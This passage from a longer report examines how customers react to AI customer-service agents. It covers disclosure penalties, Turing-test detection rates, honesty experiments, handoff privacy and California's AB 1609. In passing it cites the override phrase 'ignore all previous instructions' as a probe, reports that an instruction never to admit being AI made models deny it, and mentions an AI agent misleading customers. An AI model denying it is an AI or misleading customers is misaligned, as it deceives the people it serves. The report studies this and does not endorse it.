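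Part of the penalty for disclosing a chatbot comes from doubts about its competence. In the loan calls, customers who knew about the chatbot rated it less knowledgeable. In the high-stakes electricity chat, Leon's perceived competence fell the most, by 0.58 points, even though participants had just read how Leon solved the problem. These doubts seem to be fading, since people in studies from 2020 onward rated AI about as competent as humans on average.

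Dislike of bots is more persistent than doubt about them. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), which Mozafari and colleagues summarize, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers varied both whether the partner was a bot or a human and what they told participants about the partner, so some people played a bot they believed was human. Bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants did not recover from this bias, even though they could see how the bot played, which should have made any doubt fade.

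Elmashhara, Silva and Hammerschmidt (2025), in *When sales agents aren't human*, call this preference for humans "speciesism" and find that it lowers trust in AI sales agents even when the agents work perfectly. They recommend disclosing the AI before the conversation and giving it more social presence through humor, emojis and personalization. A chatbot's jokes may suit a sales chat but are unlikely to help an angry customer.

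The label matters most when the reply is meant to express sympathy. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from humans, but that people felt less heard once they knew an AI had written them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people also valued a human's reply less when they suspected that AI had helped to write it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews further experiments in which readers rated the same text much higher under a "human" label than under an "AI" label.

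People who react this way may not be mistaken. A customer may value "I'm so sorry about your mother" because someone took the time to write it, and better wording from an AI agent doesn't replace that. This part of the penalty may therefore persist however much the technology improves. In a mixed service, the company can let the AI agent close a dead customer's account and have a human agent write the condolences.

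Dislike of AI alone can't explain how disclosure affects trust, however. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. If people simply disliked AI, they should also have trusted the profiles less when they believed AI had written all of them. Mixed customer service resembles the condition in which trust fell. By contrast, the plain AI banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no measurable effect, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI.

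### When customers find out later

Researchers have tested late discovery less often than early disclosure. Participants in the electricity experiments learned only after the chat that Leon was a chatbot. If they felt deceived, their ratings of its honesty should have fallen. In the high-stakes version, these ratings fell by 0.29 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.06, so it is unclear whether participants felt deceived. The test was also mild, because Leon never claimed to be human, many participants had guessed that it was a chatbot, and nobody had a real contract at risk.

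Schilke and Reimann tested discovery more directly. In their 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people and organizations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less because using it seemed less legitimate, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). In one experiment, trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the users disclosed it themselves. These experiments concern people who use AI in their own work, so they apply most closely to human agents who send AI-drafted replies. Such an agent is exposed in much the same way when a customer notices a leftover AI instruction in a supposedly personal email.

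The chatbot in the loan experiment lost fewer sales when it disclosed late, but sales figures don't measure any resentment among customers who learn they were dealing with a chatbot after agreeing to a loan. To detect that, the company would have to look at cancellations, complaints and repeat business over the following months. It also could not disclose this late in the EU, where the law requires earlier notice.

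### The business case for silence

Luo concluded from the loan experiment that "a chatbot can be effective in helping to drive sales", but that customers buy far less when they find out it is a robot (Fox School of Business, *Chatbots can help improve sales*, 2020). On this view, the notice triggers a prejudice that may have led customers to hang up on an offer that suited them. The chatbot otherwise sold as well as the best staff, and the loan was the same whoever described it.

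The same figures can also count against the company. If 80 of 100 buyers would not have bought had they known about the chatbot, the fact clearly mattered to them, which is the central issue under both the FTC's policy and EU consumer law. A company can't easily argue both that a notice would sharply reduce its sales and that leaving it out was immaterial.

Customers can have good reasons to care whether a person is calling. They may stay on the line out of politeness, or assume that someone with a conscience and a job to lose stands behind the advice. If they take out a loan because of those mistaken beliefs, they are harmed even if it is fairly priced, because they took on debt for false reasons. Customers' reactions don't always justify disclosure. Nobody would require a company to disclose a salesperson's religion, for example, even if some customers bought less after learning it. But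 that rule protects the salesperson from discrimination, and a sales bot has no comparable interest.

Disclosing the AI does not prevent every harm to shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 paper, reports two experiments in which 2,012 people shopped with search tools or AI chatbots, some of which promoted sponsored products. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted items did not adequately protect shoppers from the chatbots' influence.

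Silence also carries a commercial risk, because customers may find out. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice for people who post AI-generated content online, and a simplified version works for customer service. Let a customer value the service at 1 if she believes a person provided it, and at *f* if the company tells her it was an AI. If she discovers that the company hid the AI, the value falls further, to *f* × *k*, where *k* is also less than 1. If the chance of discovery is *p*, silence is worth (1 − *p*) + *pfk* on average, and disclosure is worth *f*. Silence therefore pays only if

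*p* < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *fk*).

Suppose disclosure reduces a customer's value to the company by 10%, so *f* is 0.9, and a customer who finds out without being told is worth half as much as one who was told, so *k* is 0.5. The company then gains from staying silent only if fewer than about 18% of customers find out. If disclosure reduces value as much as it did in the loan calls, *f* is about 0.2, and the company gains from silence until about 89% find out. The figure for *k* is an assumption, and a company that loses customers for good after a scandal should use a much lower one.

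A helpdesk would struggle to keep the discovery rate below 18%, because its customers come back, compare answers on forums as Cursor's did, and may ask the AI agent directly what it is. A company that calls each stranger once to sell something can hide its AI more easily, but the loan experiment suggests that those customers are also the most likely to have refused if they had known.

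## How customers behave when they cannot tell who is answering

A customer may not know who is answering because the company gave no notice, or because she missed the notice or doesn't believe it. In a survey of 503 UK adults for *RealityTest*, 62.6% remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Customer service accounted for 90% of the experiences they described, many of them with shops and banks.

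Customers who cannot tell who is answering have to guess, and a wrong guess can hurt them. They may mistake an AI agent for a person and believe that someone has considered their complaint, or mistake a human agent for an AI and hang up on someone who could have helped.

### How well people can tell

Much of the evidence comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to pick out the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyzed 1,023 games played by students and paid online participants. The judge chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, and a typical game lasted about four minutes and eight messages.

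Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% when it was told only to convince the judge that it was human. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, in 23%. Extra time did not help the judges much. In another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, they picked the newer GPT-5, with the slangy persona, 59% of the time.

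Few companies want their helpdesk to sound like a teenager using slang, so the 36% may be the better guide to customer service. But the judges knew that one of the two was a machine, could compare them side by side, and had no other task. A customer sees only one conversation and is thinking about something else, such as a refund.

In an earlier online game by Jannai and colleagues, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each player had only one partner, which made it closer to a helpdesk. Players correctly identified human partners 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested the researchers' prediction that Finnish judges would do better in their own language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the study could easily have missed a modest ability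 to tell the difference, but it found no sign of a strong one.

How well people detect AI voices depends on what they hear. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognized recordings of AI-generated voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Whole conversations were easier to judge. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,968 judgments of recorded conversations, most of them under a minute long. Nine voice systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time. They followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

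| Test | AI taken for human | Human taken for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text game with one partner (Jannai and colleagues) | 40% | 27% |
| Five-minute text game, GPT-4.5 with persona (Jones and Bergen) | 73% | 73% |
| Fifteen-minute text game, GPT-5 with persona (Jones and Bergen) | 59% | 59% |
| Recorded voices (Barrington and colleagues) | About 40% | Not given here |
| Recorded spoken conversations (Li and colleagues) | 7% to 31% | 13% in English, 30% in Chinese |

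The two percentages are equal in Jones and Bergen's games because a judge who picks the AI automatically rejects the person.

Callers may be better or worse than Li and colleagues' listeners at telling a bot from a person. A caller can treat a slow reply as a clue, which the listeners could not do because the researchers had evened out the pauses in the recordings. But companies can make a bot harder to detect by adding hesitations, as the Chinese freight platform did when it gave its voice bot fillers such as "um". The voice systems in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may pass as human more often.

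It is unclear whether experience helps people tell an AI from a human. In Li and colleagues' study, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots often. Brief training did not help listeners either, according to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, although their brains began to respond differently to real and artificial voices. None of these experiments took place in customer service, but they give a company little reason to assume that its customers can tell whether an AI or a human is answering.

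### What people do when they are unsure

Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, and asked outright whether the other party was human in 19%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least successful, perhaps because models are trained on many descriptions of both. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though better judges may simply have chosen those methods. A customer who tries them on a human agent risks having the chat closed.

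Only about 3% of the replies that people wrote for *RealityTest* used a trick of this kind. Direct questions were most common in commercial scenarios and rarer in dating scenarios, probably because asking could offend a real match. Among the people whose replies contained no test, some continued the conversation, some ended it, some checked whether the situation was genuine, and some had misunderstood the task.

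A customer trying to trace a parcel would probably do less to test whether an AI or a human is answering than research participants who were asked to find out. A company that searches its transcripts for "Are you a bot?" will therefore miss many customers who wondered but never asked.

Some customers demand a person without first asking whether they are already talking to one. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot. Of those, 44% had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone. In the same poll, 17% admitted to swearing, and more than half of respondents would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away.

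Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll. The answers describe people who thought they had recognized a bot, but customers act on what they believe, so a human agent who sounds like one may get the same treatment.

### Shorter and blunter messages

Customers write differently to AI chatbots than to human agents. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study by two Amazon researchers, compared messages that customers sent to each in the early part of a conversation, when the customer explains the problem. A language model scored each message. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, and their vocabulary was slightly more varied. The two sets were about equally informative, clear and emotional.

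Zhang and Yu compared what customers wrote to each kind of agent, but they did not ask customers whom they thought they were writing to. They also did not assign customers at random, so people who reached a human agent may have had different problems from those who did not.

Zhang and Yu describe an earlier study that came closer to isolating the effect of what users believed about who was answering. It compared people's use of a hybrid chat service when the service disclosed that human agents were involved and when it concealed this. Users who knew that people were involved wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared what impression they made. Similarly, a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, summarized in *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), found that in general conversation people worked harder to reach a shared understanding with an agent that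 appeared fully human.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, did the opposite, keeping belief constant and changing who was really there. They told 22 people that they would be texting two humans for a week, but one of the two was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, against 18% of the human operator's. The study was small and concerned romance scams, so the percentages don't carry over to a helpdesk. But participants had no reason to hold back from the AI, because they thought it was a person. This suggests that customers are blunt in service chats because of what they believe about the agent, not as an automatic response to AI-written text.

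Evidence from general chat is less clear. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) cites older research in which people were briefer and less polite with machines and quicker to end the conversation. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations with AI as blunt in 81.5% of cases and polite in 5.6%, but it has no comparable figure for conversations between people, and colleagues also send each other plenty of terse messages. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt their style to an AI's about as much as they do to another person's. This is compatible with the findings on politeness, because someone can adopt an AI's phrasing without thanking it.

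Blunter messages matter to companies that train their software on past conversations with human agents. Zhang and Yu trained a model to recognize what customers wanted, and adding terse and formal rewrites of the same messages to its training data made it 2.9% more accurate. Polishing customers' terse messages before the model processed them made it 1.9% less accurate, perhaps because the rewriting removed useful information.

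### Human agents mistaken for AI

Human agents have noticed that customers suspect them of being AI. One Reddit thread collected for *RealityTest*, from about July 2025, is titled "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI". This happens outside customer service too. On a forum for the dating app Bumble, one user wrote that a match had mistaken them for a bot and stopped replying. Threads like these can't show how often people are mistaken for AI, but the experiments suggest that it is not rare. In Li and colleagues' recordings, listeners mistook 13% of the English-speaking humans and 30% of the Chinese-speaking humans for machines.

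Good customer service may make customers more likely to mistake a human agent for an AI. Among Jones and Bergen's judges, those who picked someone as human for *not* knowing something tended to be right. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude for an AI. If customers use the same clues, a human agent who is courteous, knows every tariff and writes in complete sentences will look artificial. Companies train their staff to be like this and often give them stock phrases as well. In the service described by Harvard D3, customers also suspected a bot because AI-assisted agents answered too quickly.

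Customers who suspect that an AI is answering are sometimes partly right. A human agent who sends an AI-drafted reply can truthfully say "I'm a real person", but the customer may have noticed that a person did not write the message.

Suspicion of AI can make customers less courteous to human agents, and in the experiments on Airbnb profiles and expressions of sympathy, it also made people trust or value a human's words less. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who keep meeting AI they can't recognize may become suspicious by default, which takes constant mental effort. Customers would then suspect even honest human agents because other companies hadn't disclosed their bots.

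The woman with the $80 fee could easily make this mistake. If she doesn't realize that a human agent has taken over, she may not bother to repeat her argument about the terms, and he may never hear it.

### How often "this is a human" is right

Suppose AI agents handle 70% of a company's conversations, and customers judge correctly 60% of the time whether the agent is an AI or a human. Out of 1,000 conversations:

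| | Customer thinks "AI" | Customer thinks "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Human agent | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Customers are right 180 of the 460 times they think they have reached a human (39%) and 420 of the 540 times they think they have reached an AI (78%). Overall, they are right 60% of the time, but they would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed "AI".

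The word "human" is such a poor guess because there are so many AI agents to be wrong about. If customers are equally good at recognizing both kinds of agent, their accuracy has to exceed the AI's share of conversations before "this is a human" is more likely right than wrong. With 70% AI, they would need to be right about 95% of the time for nine in ten of those guesses to be correct. As companies automate more, the same skill is worth less:

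| AI's share of conversations | "This is a human" is right | "This is an AI" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 39% | 78% |
| 90% | 14% | 93% |

The 60% accuracy is an assumption, since none of these studies measured accuracy among real customers. With Jannai and colleagues' figures, 73% for humans and 60% for bots, a customer's guess of "this is a human" would be right 44% of the time instead of 39%. Customers might do better on the phone. If they recognized human agents as often as Li and colleagues' English-language listeners did, and AI agents passed as human as often as the most convincing voice system did, that guess would be right about 55% of the time.

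How much a customer learns by asking whether an agent is human depends on how often AI agents admit to being AI. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is human. Suppose also that human agents always say they are human, and AI agents either admit to being AI or claim to be human. Hearing "I'm human" raises her confidence to about 90% if AI agents admit to being AI 95% of the time, to 46% if they admit it half the time, and to only 31% if they admit it 5% of the time. *RealityTest* found that a single instruction never to admit being an AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%, even in the models that had scored best. A customer can't see the company's instructions, so she doesn't know how much to trust the answer.

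### Labeling human agents too

Disclosure laws such as the EU's Article 50(1) and Maine's require companies to identify their AI but not their human agents. If a company labels only its AI, customers have to work out what a missing label means. Suppose AI handles 700 conversations and humans handle 300, and customers notice the label in 90% of the AI conversations. They will notice no label in 70 AI conversations and all 300 human ones, so a customer who notices no label has an 81% chance of having reached a person. But customers can infer this only if they know that the company always labels its AI. Otherwise they have to guess from the agent's style, and they will mistake the human for a bot in 120 of the 300 human conversations.

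A label such as "Daniel, a person on our support team" removes most of that doubt, as long as it is accurate. If the company wrongly shows it in 1% of AI conversations, for example because the label stays on the screen after Daniel leaves, a customer who sees it can be 98% sure that a person is answering. If the error rate is 5%, the customer can be only 90% sure. The company's software should therefore set the label for each message according to which account sent it.

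The label should appear in the interface as well as in the message text. An AI agent can write "I'm a real person", but it can't change the label beside its name unless the company lets it. On the phone there is no interface, so human agents have to say that they are human, and callers have less reason to believe them.

Labeling human agents as human has drawbacks. Customers who see that some conversations get a person may all ask for one. Agents may not want strangers to know their full names, but a first name or job title is enough. The label also becomes misleading if agents send AI drafts without reading them, so a company should fix its review of drafts before it starts labeling replies as human.

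## Whether customers are as honest with AI as with people

Whether a customer believes she is dealing with an AI or a person can affect her honesty as well as her politeness. Honesty can mean not lying for gain, for example about whether she wore a coat before returning it, or admitting something embarrassing, such as a debt, an illness or a mistake. In experiments, people lied for gain more often to machines than to other people. Some experiments also found that people are more open with machines about embarrassing matters, but recent results are mixed.

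Both effects could arise because people don't expect a machine to judge them. A customer claiming for a stolen bicycle may have to decide whether to admit that she left it unlocked. She would be less embarrassed either to admit this or to lie about it to an AI agent, and lying may get her claim paid.

### Lying for money

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2). Nobody watched the tosses, so students could lie without being caught. Some students reported to a member of the research team by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the team's voices.

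The researchers could estimate how much each group lied, but not who had lied. Half of all tosses of a fair coin should win. If *m* is the share of losing tosses that people report as wins, the share of reported wins is *r* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*r* − 1. Suppose a group reports 60 wins in 100 tosses. About 50 were real, so people reported about 10 of the 50 losing tosses as wins, or 20%. This assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss.

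| How students reported | Share of tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 53.5% in 2013, 54.0% in 2014 | 7%, 8% |
| Typed chat with a person | 55.9% | 12% |
| Automated system with a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20% |
| Online form | 62.0% in 2013, 61.3% in 2014 | 24%, 23% |

Students lied about three times as often on the form as in a call with a person, and about twice as often as in a typed chat. The comparison with typed chat is closer to what happens when a helpdesk replaces its chat staff with an AI agent. The rates are uncertain because the formula doubles any sampling error. The plausible range for the lying rate with the recorded voice is about 11% to 29%.

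The human voice made little difference when students knew that nobody was on the line, so a company can't assume that a warm voice will make callers more honest with its AI agent. But the automated system only prompted students for their results, whereas today's AI agents hold a conversation and may seem more like observers. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when alone. An AI agent that begins "I can see that your parcel arrived on Tuesday" might discourage a false claim, if only because the customer learns that the company has a record.

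Students were also more likely to report a suspiciously high number of wins to a machine. Luck alone would produce eight or more wins in ten tosses 5.5% of the time. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers knew everyone's name in every condition and had promised not to ask questions about the results. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that students wanted to look honest to the person listening.

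In a second experiment, 380 other students reported ten tosses online, then chose whether to report the next ten by form or in a call. They split almost evenly, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. Cohn has suggested that companies could use such differences to direct their fraud checks (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022).

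A customer's choice of channel would be a crude way to screen for dishonesty. A student who had claimed ten wins was only about 19 percentage points more likely to choose the form than one who had claimed five, and half of all students chose it. Customers also use chatbots for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as needing help at midnight or being deaf. A company that sends everyone to its AI agent first can't use this screen, because its customers don't choose the channel.

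### Guilt and the fear of being judged

Later experiments put people in situations closer to customer service. In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) asked 128 UK adults to imagine buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% voucher and having the helpdesk apply a 30% discount by mistake. Participants rated how likely they were to keep the extra £200. The average was 5.41 out of 7 when a chatbot had made the mistake and 4.74 when an employee named Alex had. Participants worried less about making a bad impression on the chatbot, which statistically accounted for the gap.

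In a pilot, 94 people estimated how much a traveler named Sam would claim for lost luggage worth £500 if claims of up to £1,500 needed no proof. They expected Sam to claim £807 if an AI handled the request and £726 if an employee did.

Sympathy for Alex may explain part of the laptop result. Participants could have worried about getting an employee into trouble, and in the story Alex apologized and answered personally, while the chatbot followed an "automated protocol". The follow-up experiments are less convincing than the first. One with 241 people found a similar gap, but its reported averages and standard deviations are impossible on the seven-point scale it describes, so the size of the gap is unclear. In another, 196 people had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, and the difference between chatbot and employee was small enough to be due to chance.

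Other researchers attribute the difference to guilt. Espartel and colleagues list several experiments, set in shops, restaurants and hotels, in which people behaved worse toward machines because they expected to feel less guilty. Guilt and fear of judgment often go together, but they may call for different remedies. A customer who fears judgment may be more honest when a person is listening, while one who thinks cheating a machine hurts nobody might respond better to a reminder that other customers pay for false claims.

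Customers may be more honest with humans in some situations and with AI in others. Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi (2026), in *Robots with hearts*, summarize experiments by Giroux and colleagues in which shoppers were less likely to report errors at an AI checkout than at a human one. They also describe work by Liu and colleagues in which customers excluded by a restaurant or hotel behaved worse if a human had excluded them than if a robot had. A customer who feels snubbed by a human agent may therefore have fewer scruples about cheating the company than one turned down by an AI agent.

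Disclosing an AI agent could make some customers less honest. Espartel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on retail fraud that linked disclosure of the AI to unethical behavior through the same weaker fear of judgment. Hiding the AI for this reason would usually leave the provider in breach of Article 50(1) in the EU, and it would not affect customers who guess that they are talking to an AI. Checking the claims works whether or not customers think they are talking to an AI.

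General reminders about being judged may not help much. Before reading the laptop story, some participants in the last experiment wrote about a time they had worried about being judged. This did not make them feel more judged by the chatbot. Espartel and colleagues recommend human oversight instead, but they did not test whether customers behave better when they know a person will check their claim.

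The students who tossed coins all knew that the research team would see the results and pay them, yet those who reported to a machine still lied more. A notice that "our staff may review this claim" may therefore discourage lying less than a person who is listening at the time, unless the staff can check the facts and customers know it.

### Measuring honesty in a real service

Insurers, lenders and shops can't work out how much more their own customers would lie to a current AI agent from coin-toss experiments from 2013 or hypothetical scenarios about laptops. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* includes a field study as well as four scenario experiments, but it compares two kinds of AI agent, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI replaces a person. People behaved less ethically toward an AI in the role of a servant than toward one in the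 role of a partner, which may help a company write its agent's instructions.

A company can measure this with a more general version of the coin formula. Suppose a shop gives refunds only for unopened goods, and inspections show that a share *q* of returned items really are unopened. If a share *r* of customers say that theirs is unopened, the share of the others who make a false statement is

*m* = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

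For a fair coin, *q* is 0.5, which gives 2*r* − 1 again. Suppose a shop randomly assigns customers to an AI agent or a human agent. Inspections show that 80% of items in both groups are unopened, but 88% of customers in the AI group and 84% in the human group say their item is unopened. By the formula, 40% of customers with opened items made a false statement to the AI agent, compared with 20% to the human agent.

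Some of these customers will have made honest mistakes, so the shop shouldn't treat 40% as the fraud rate. The difference between the two groups is more informative, if both agents ask the same question. The shop also needs to assign customers at random, because otherwise the AI agent might get only the simple returns.

The shop should also count customers who give up on their claims. An AI agent that demands six photographs may reduce refunds by driving away honest customers, which would look like an improvement if the shop compared only refunds.

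### Admitting embarrassing things

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines comes from a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues). The researchers recruited 239 adults for a health interview with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud, nodded and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that Ellie was fully automated, and others that a person in the next room could see and hear them and was controlling her. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a human operator ran the others.

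Participants who believed that Ellie was automated reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was in control, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6 respectively. They also made less effort to present themselves favorably. Whether a person was really operating Ellie made no measurable difference to either result.

*Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, study says* (Abrams, 2014) describes an analysis of the recorded interviews, also led by Lucas. People who thought they were alone with a computer answered more openly, even when asked questions such as "What's something you feel guilty about?", and their faces showed more intense sadness. One participant who believed that someone was listening said afterward, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

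These results have limits. Gratch and colleagues excluded 94 of the 239 participants from their analysis, many because they had not believed what the researchers told them about Ellie. The researchers also promised everyone anonymity. A customer who has logged in has already given her name, and may worry about what the company will do with her answers even if no person reads them. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* found that people were more comfortable giving chatbots sensitive health information than details that identified them.

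Later research supports parts of the finding. Lucas and colleagues tested a virtual interviewer with members of the military in two studies, and Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that it helped them disclose symptoms. One of the studies had only 29 participants and compared the virtual interviewer with the military's health questionnaire, not with a human interviewer. Bhoumik and colleagues describe experiments by Kim and colleagues (2022) in which consumers preferred to share sensitive information with an AI because they thought it could not judge them.

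Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for a medical chatbot. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, they asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that led up to the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a chatbot, a doctor typing on a computer or a doctor in the room. Average willingness to disclose was 3.85 for the chatbot, 4.23 for the typing doctor and 4.78 for the doctor in the room. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

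Alsaad and colleagues say in their abstract that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. But the difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor, the comparison that matters for a helpdesk chat, could be due to chance. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the typing doctor was human. When participants were asked whether they had chatted with a machine, their answers averaged 5.12 out of 7 for the doctor, not far below the 5.92 for the chatbot.

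People may feel safer with an AI but still tell it less. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students in Germany exchange personal answers online with a partner whose replies a person or an AI had written in advance. Students wrote shorter replies when the researchers labeled the partner an AI. Zhang and Yu's customers were also terser with chatbots. An AI agent that needs details of a customer's money troubles should therefore ask specific questions rather than wait for her to volunteer them.

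Customers also consider what they stand to gain or lose. In *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,388 Dutch participants, people were more willing to give a chatbot health information if they saw more benefits and fewer risks in using it. The experiment did not compare chatbots with humans, but it suggests why the results vary. Ellie's participants had little to lose by answering. A borrower who admits to a gambling problem might get a lower monthly payment or lose her credit line, and either could matter more to her than embarrassment.

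### When to tell customers that a person will read the conversation

Suppose a woman tells her lender's AI agent that she has missed two payments because of gambling, which she has told nobody else about. The AI agent transfers the chat, and a new message appears: "Hi, this is Daniel. I'm sorry to hear about the gambling." The label beside his name accurately shows who wrote the message, but labels like this don't show who can read the chat. By the time she sees it, Daniel has already read everything she told the AI agent.

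In Gratch and colleagues' experiment, some participants believed that Ellie was automated while a person was operating her. They were as unguarded as people who were talking only to software. An unannounced handoff or a hidden human operator exposes customers in the same way, because believing that no person is listening leads them to speak freely. A customer who discovers that a person was listening can't take back what she said, and she may say less the next time she needs help.

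The company should therefore tell customers about human readers before it asks for anything sensitive. If staff read every claim, the notice could say, "You're chatting with an AI. Our staff will read this chat when they assess your claim." If staff read only some conversations, it could say that they may read the chat to check quality or if the customer asks for a person. A notice that mentions only staff would be incomplete if an outside vendor can also read or listen, a practice that has led to lawsuits. The company should never describe a chat as private or anonymous just because an AI is answering.

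Such a notice will probably make some customers less open. Gratch and colleagues told participants that a person was watching and listening live, so their result may overstate the effect of saying that someone might read a transcript later. They cite an older survey method in which people wrote their answers on paper and sealed them in an envelope. People answered more honestly this way than when they told an interviewer, even though they knew someone would eventually read their answers. An AI agent might keep some of this advantage even if it tells customers that someone may read the conversation later.

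The company can reduce the problem further by asking for less information. A lender offering a payment plan needs to know how much the borrower can afford each month, but it often doesn't need to know why she fell behind. If the AI agent asks only about the amount, a borrower who fell behind because of gambling can get help without mentioning it.

Before a handoff, the AI agent should tell the customer that a person is about to join and what that person will see. It could also show her a short summary and let her remove details that don't matter. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested a similar idea in research interviews, where a chatbot pointed out sensitive information after the conversation and helped people edit it. The paper reported that this improved the quality of what people disclosed.

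Letting customers edit a summary works better for personal details than for evidence. A customer who wants to keep her gambling out of Daniel's summary has a good reason, but one who deletes the sentence "I left the bicycle unlocked" is changing her insurance claim. The insurer can keep her original statement and still let her correct it, as long as it has told her that claims staff can read both versions.

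## When customers can insist on a human

In most places, a company can refuse a customer who asks to talk to a person instead of an AI, because disclosure laws such as Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act require only a notice that an AI is answering. From January 1, 2027, California will give customers of very large companies a right to a human. New York City has proposed a looser rule for businesses of every size, and Spanish and EU laws also give customers rights to a human.

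### Which companies California's AB 1609 covers

California's governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, four weeks after the Assembly approved the final text by 58 votes to 18. Lawmakers rewrote the bill several times, and many descriptions of it are out of date. For example, GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but its summary still includes the Attorney General's power to write regulations, which lawmakers had removed.

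The act applies to businesses that provide goods and services and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects people whose account address is in California, so a shopper without an account may not be covered, even though the act elsewhere refers to serving "prospective" customers.

The right to a human covers only goods and paid services. The act excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. This exclusion plainly applies to someone using the free version of an app. It could also apply to a subscriber to the paid version, because the service she pays for has a free option. Cursor has a free plan, so on that reading the paying customers whom its AI agent Sam misled would have no right to a human, however large the company became.

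Lawmakers also exempted:

- phone and water companies, for services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules;
- hospitals, for nearly all their communications, including billing;
- consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit histories;
- phone and chat lines meant only for employees or other businesses.

### What large companies must disclose

Under AB 1609, a large company may never represent that a customer service chatbot is human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must also disclose clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot is artificial. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice agent has to say it aloud.

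Neither rule depends on the company's intent. An AI agent called Emma that gives truthful answers about refunds probably does not break California's older bot law, SB 1001, but from January a large retailer will have to disclose that the agent is an AI. For smaller shops, only the older law applies.

The act defines a chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", which excludes a menu of buttons. The right to a human applies more broadly, on every platform where the company provides customer service, including phone lines that use no AI.

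### Fifteen minutes or an appointment

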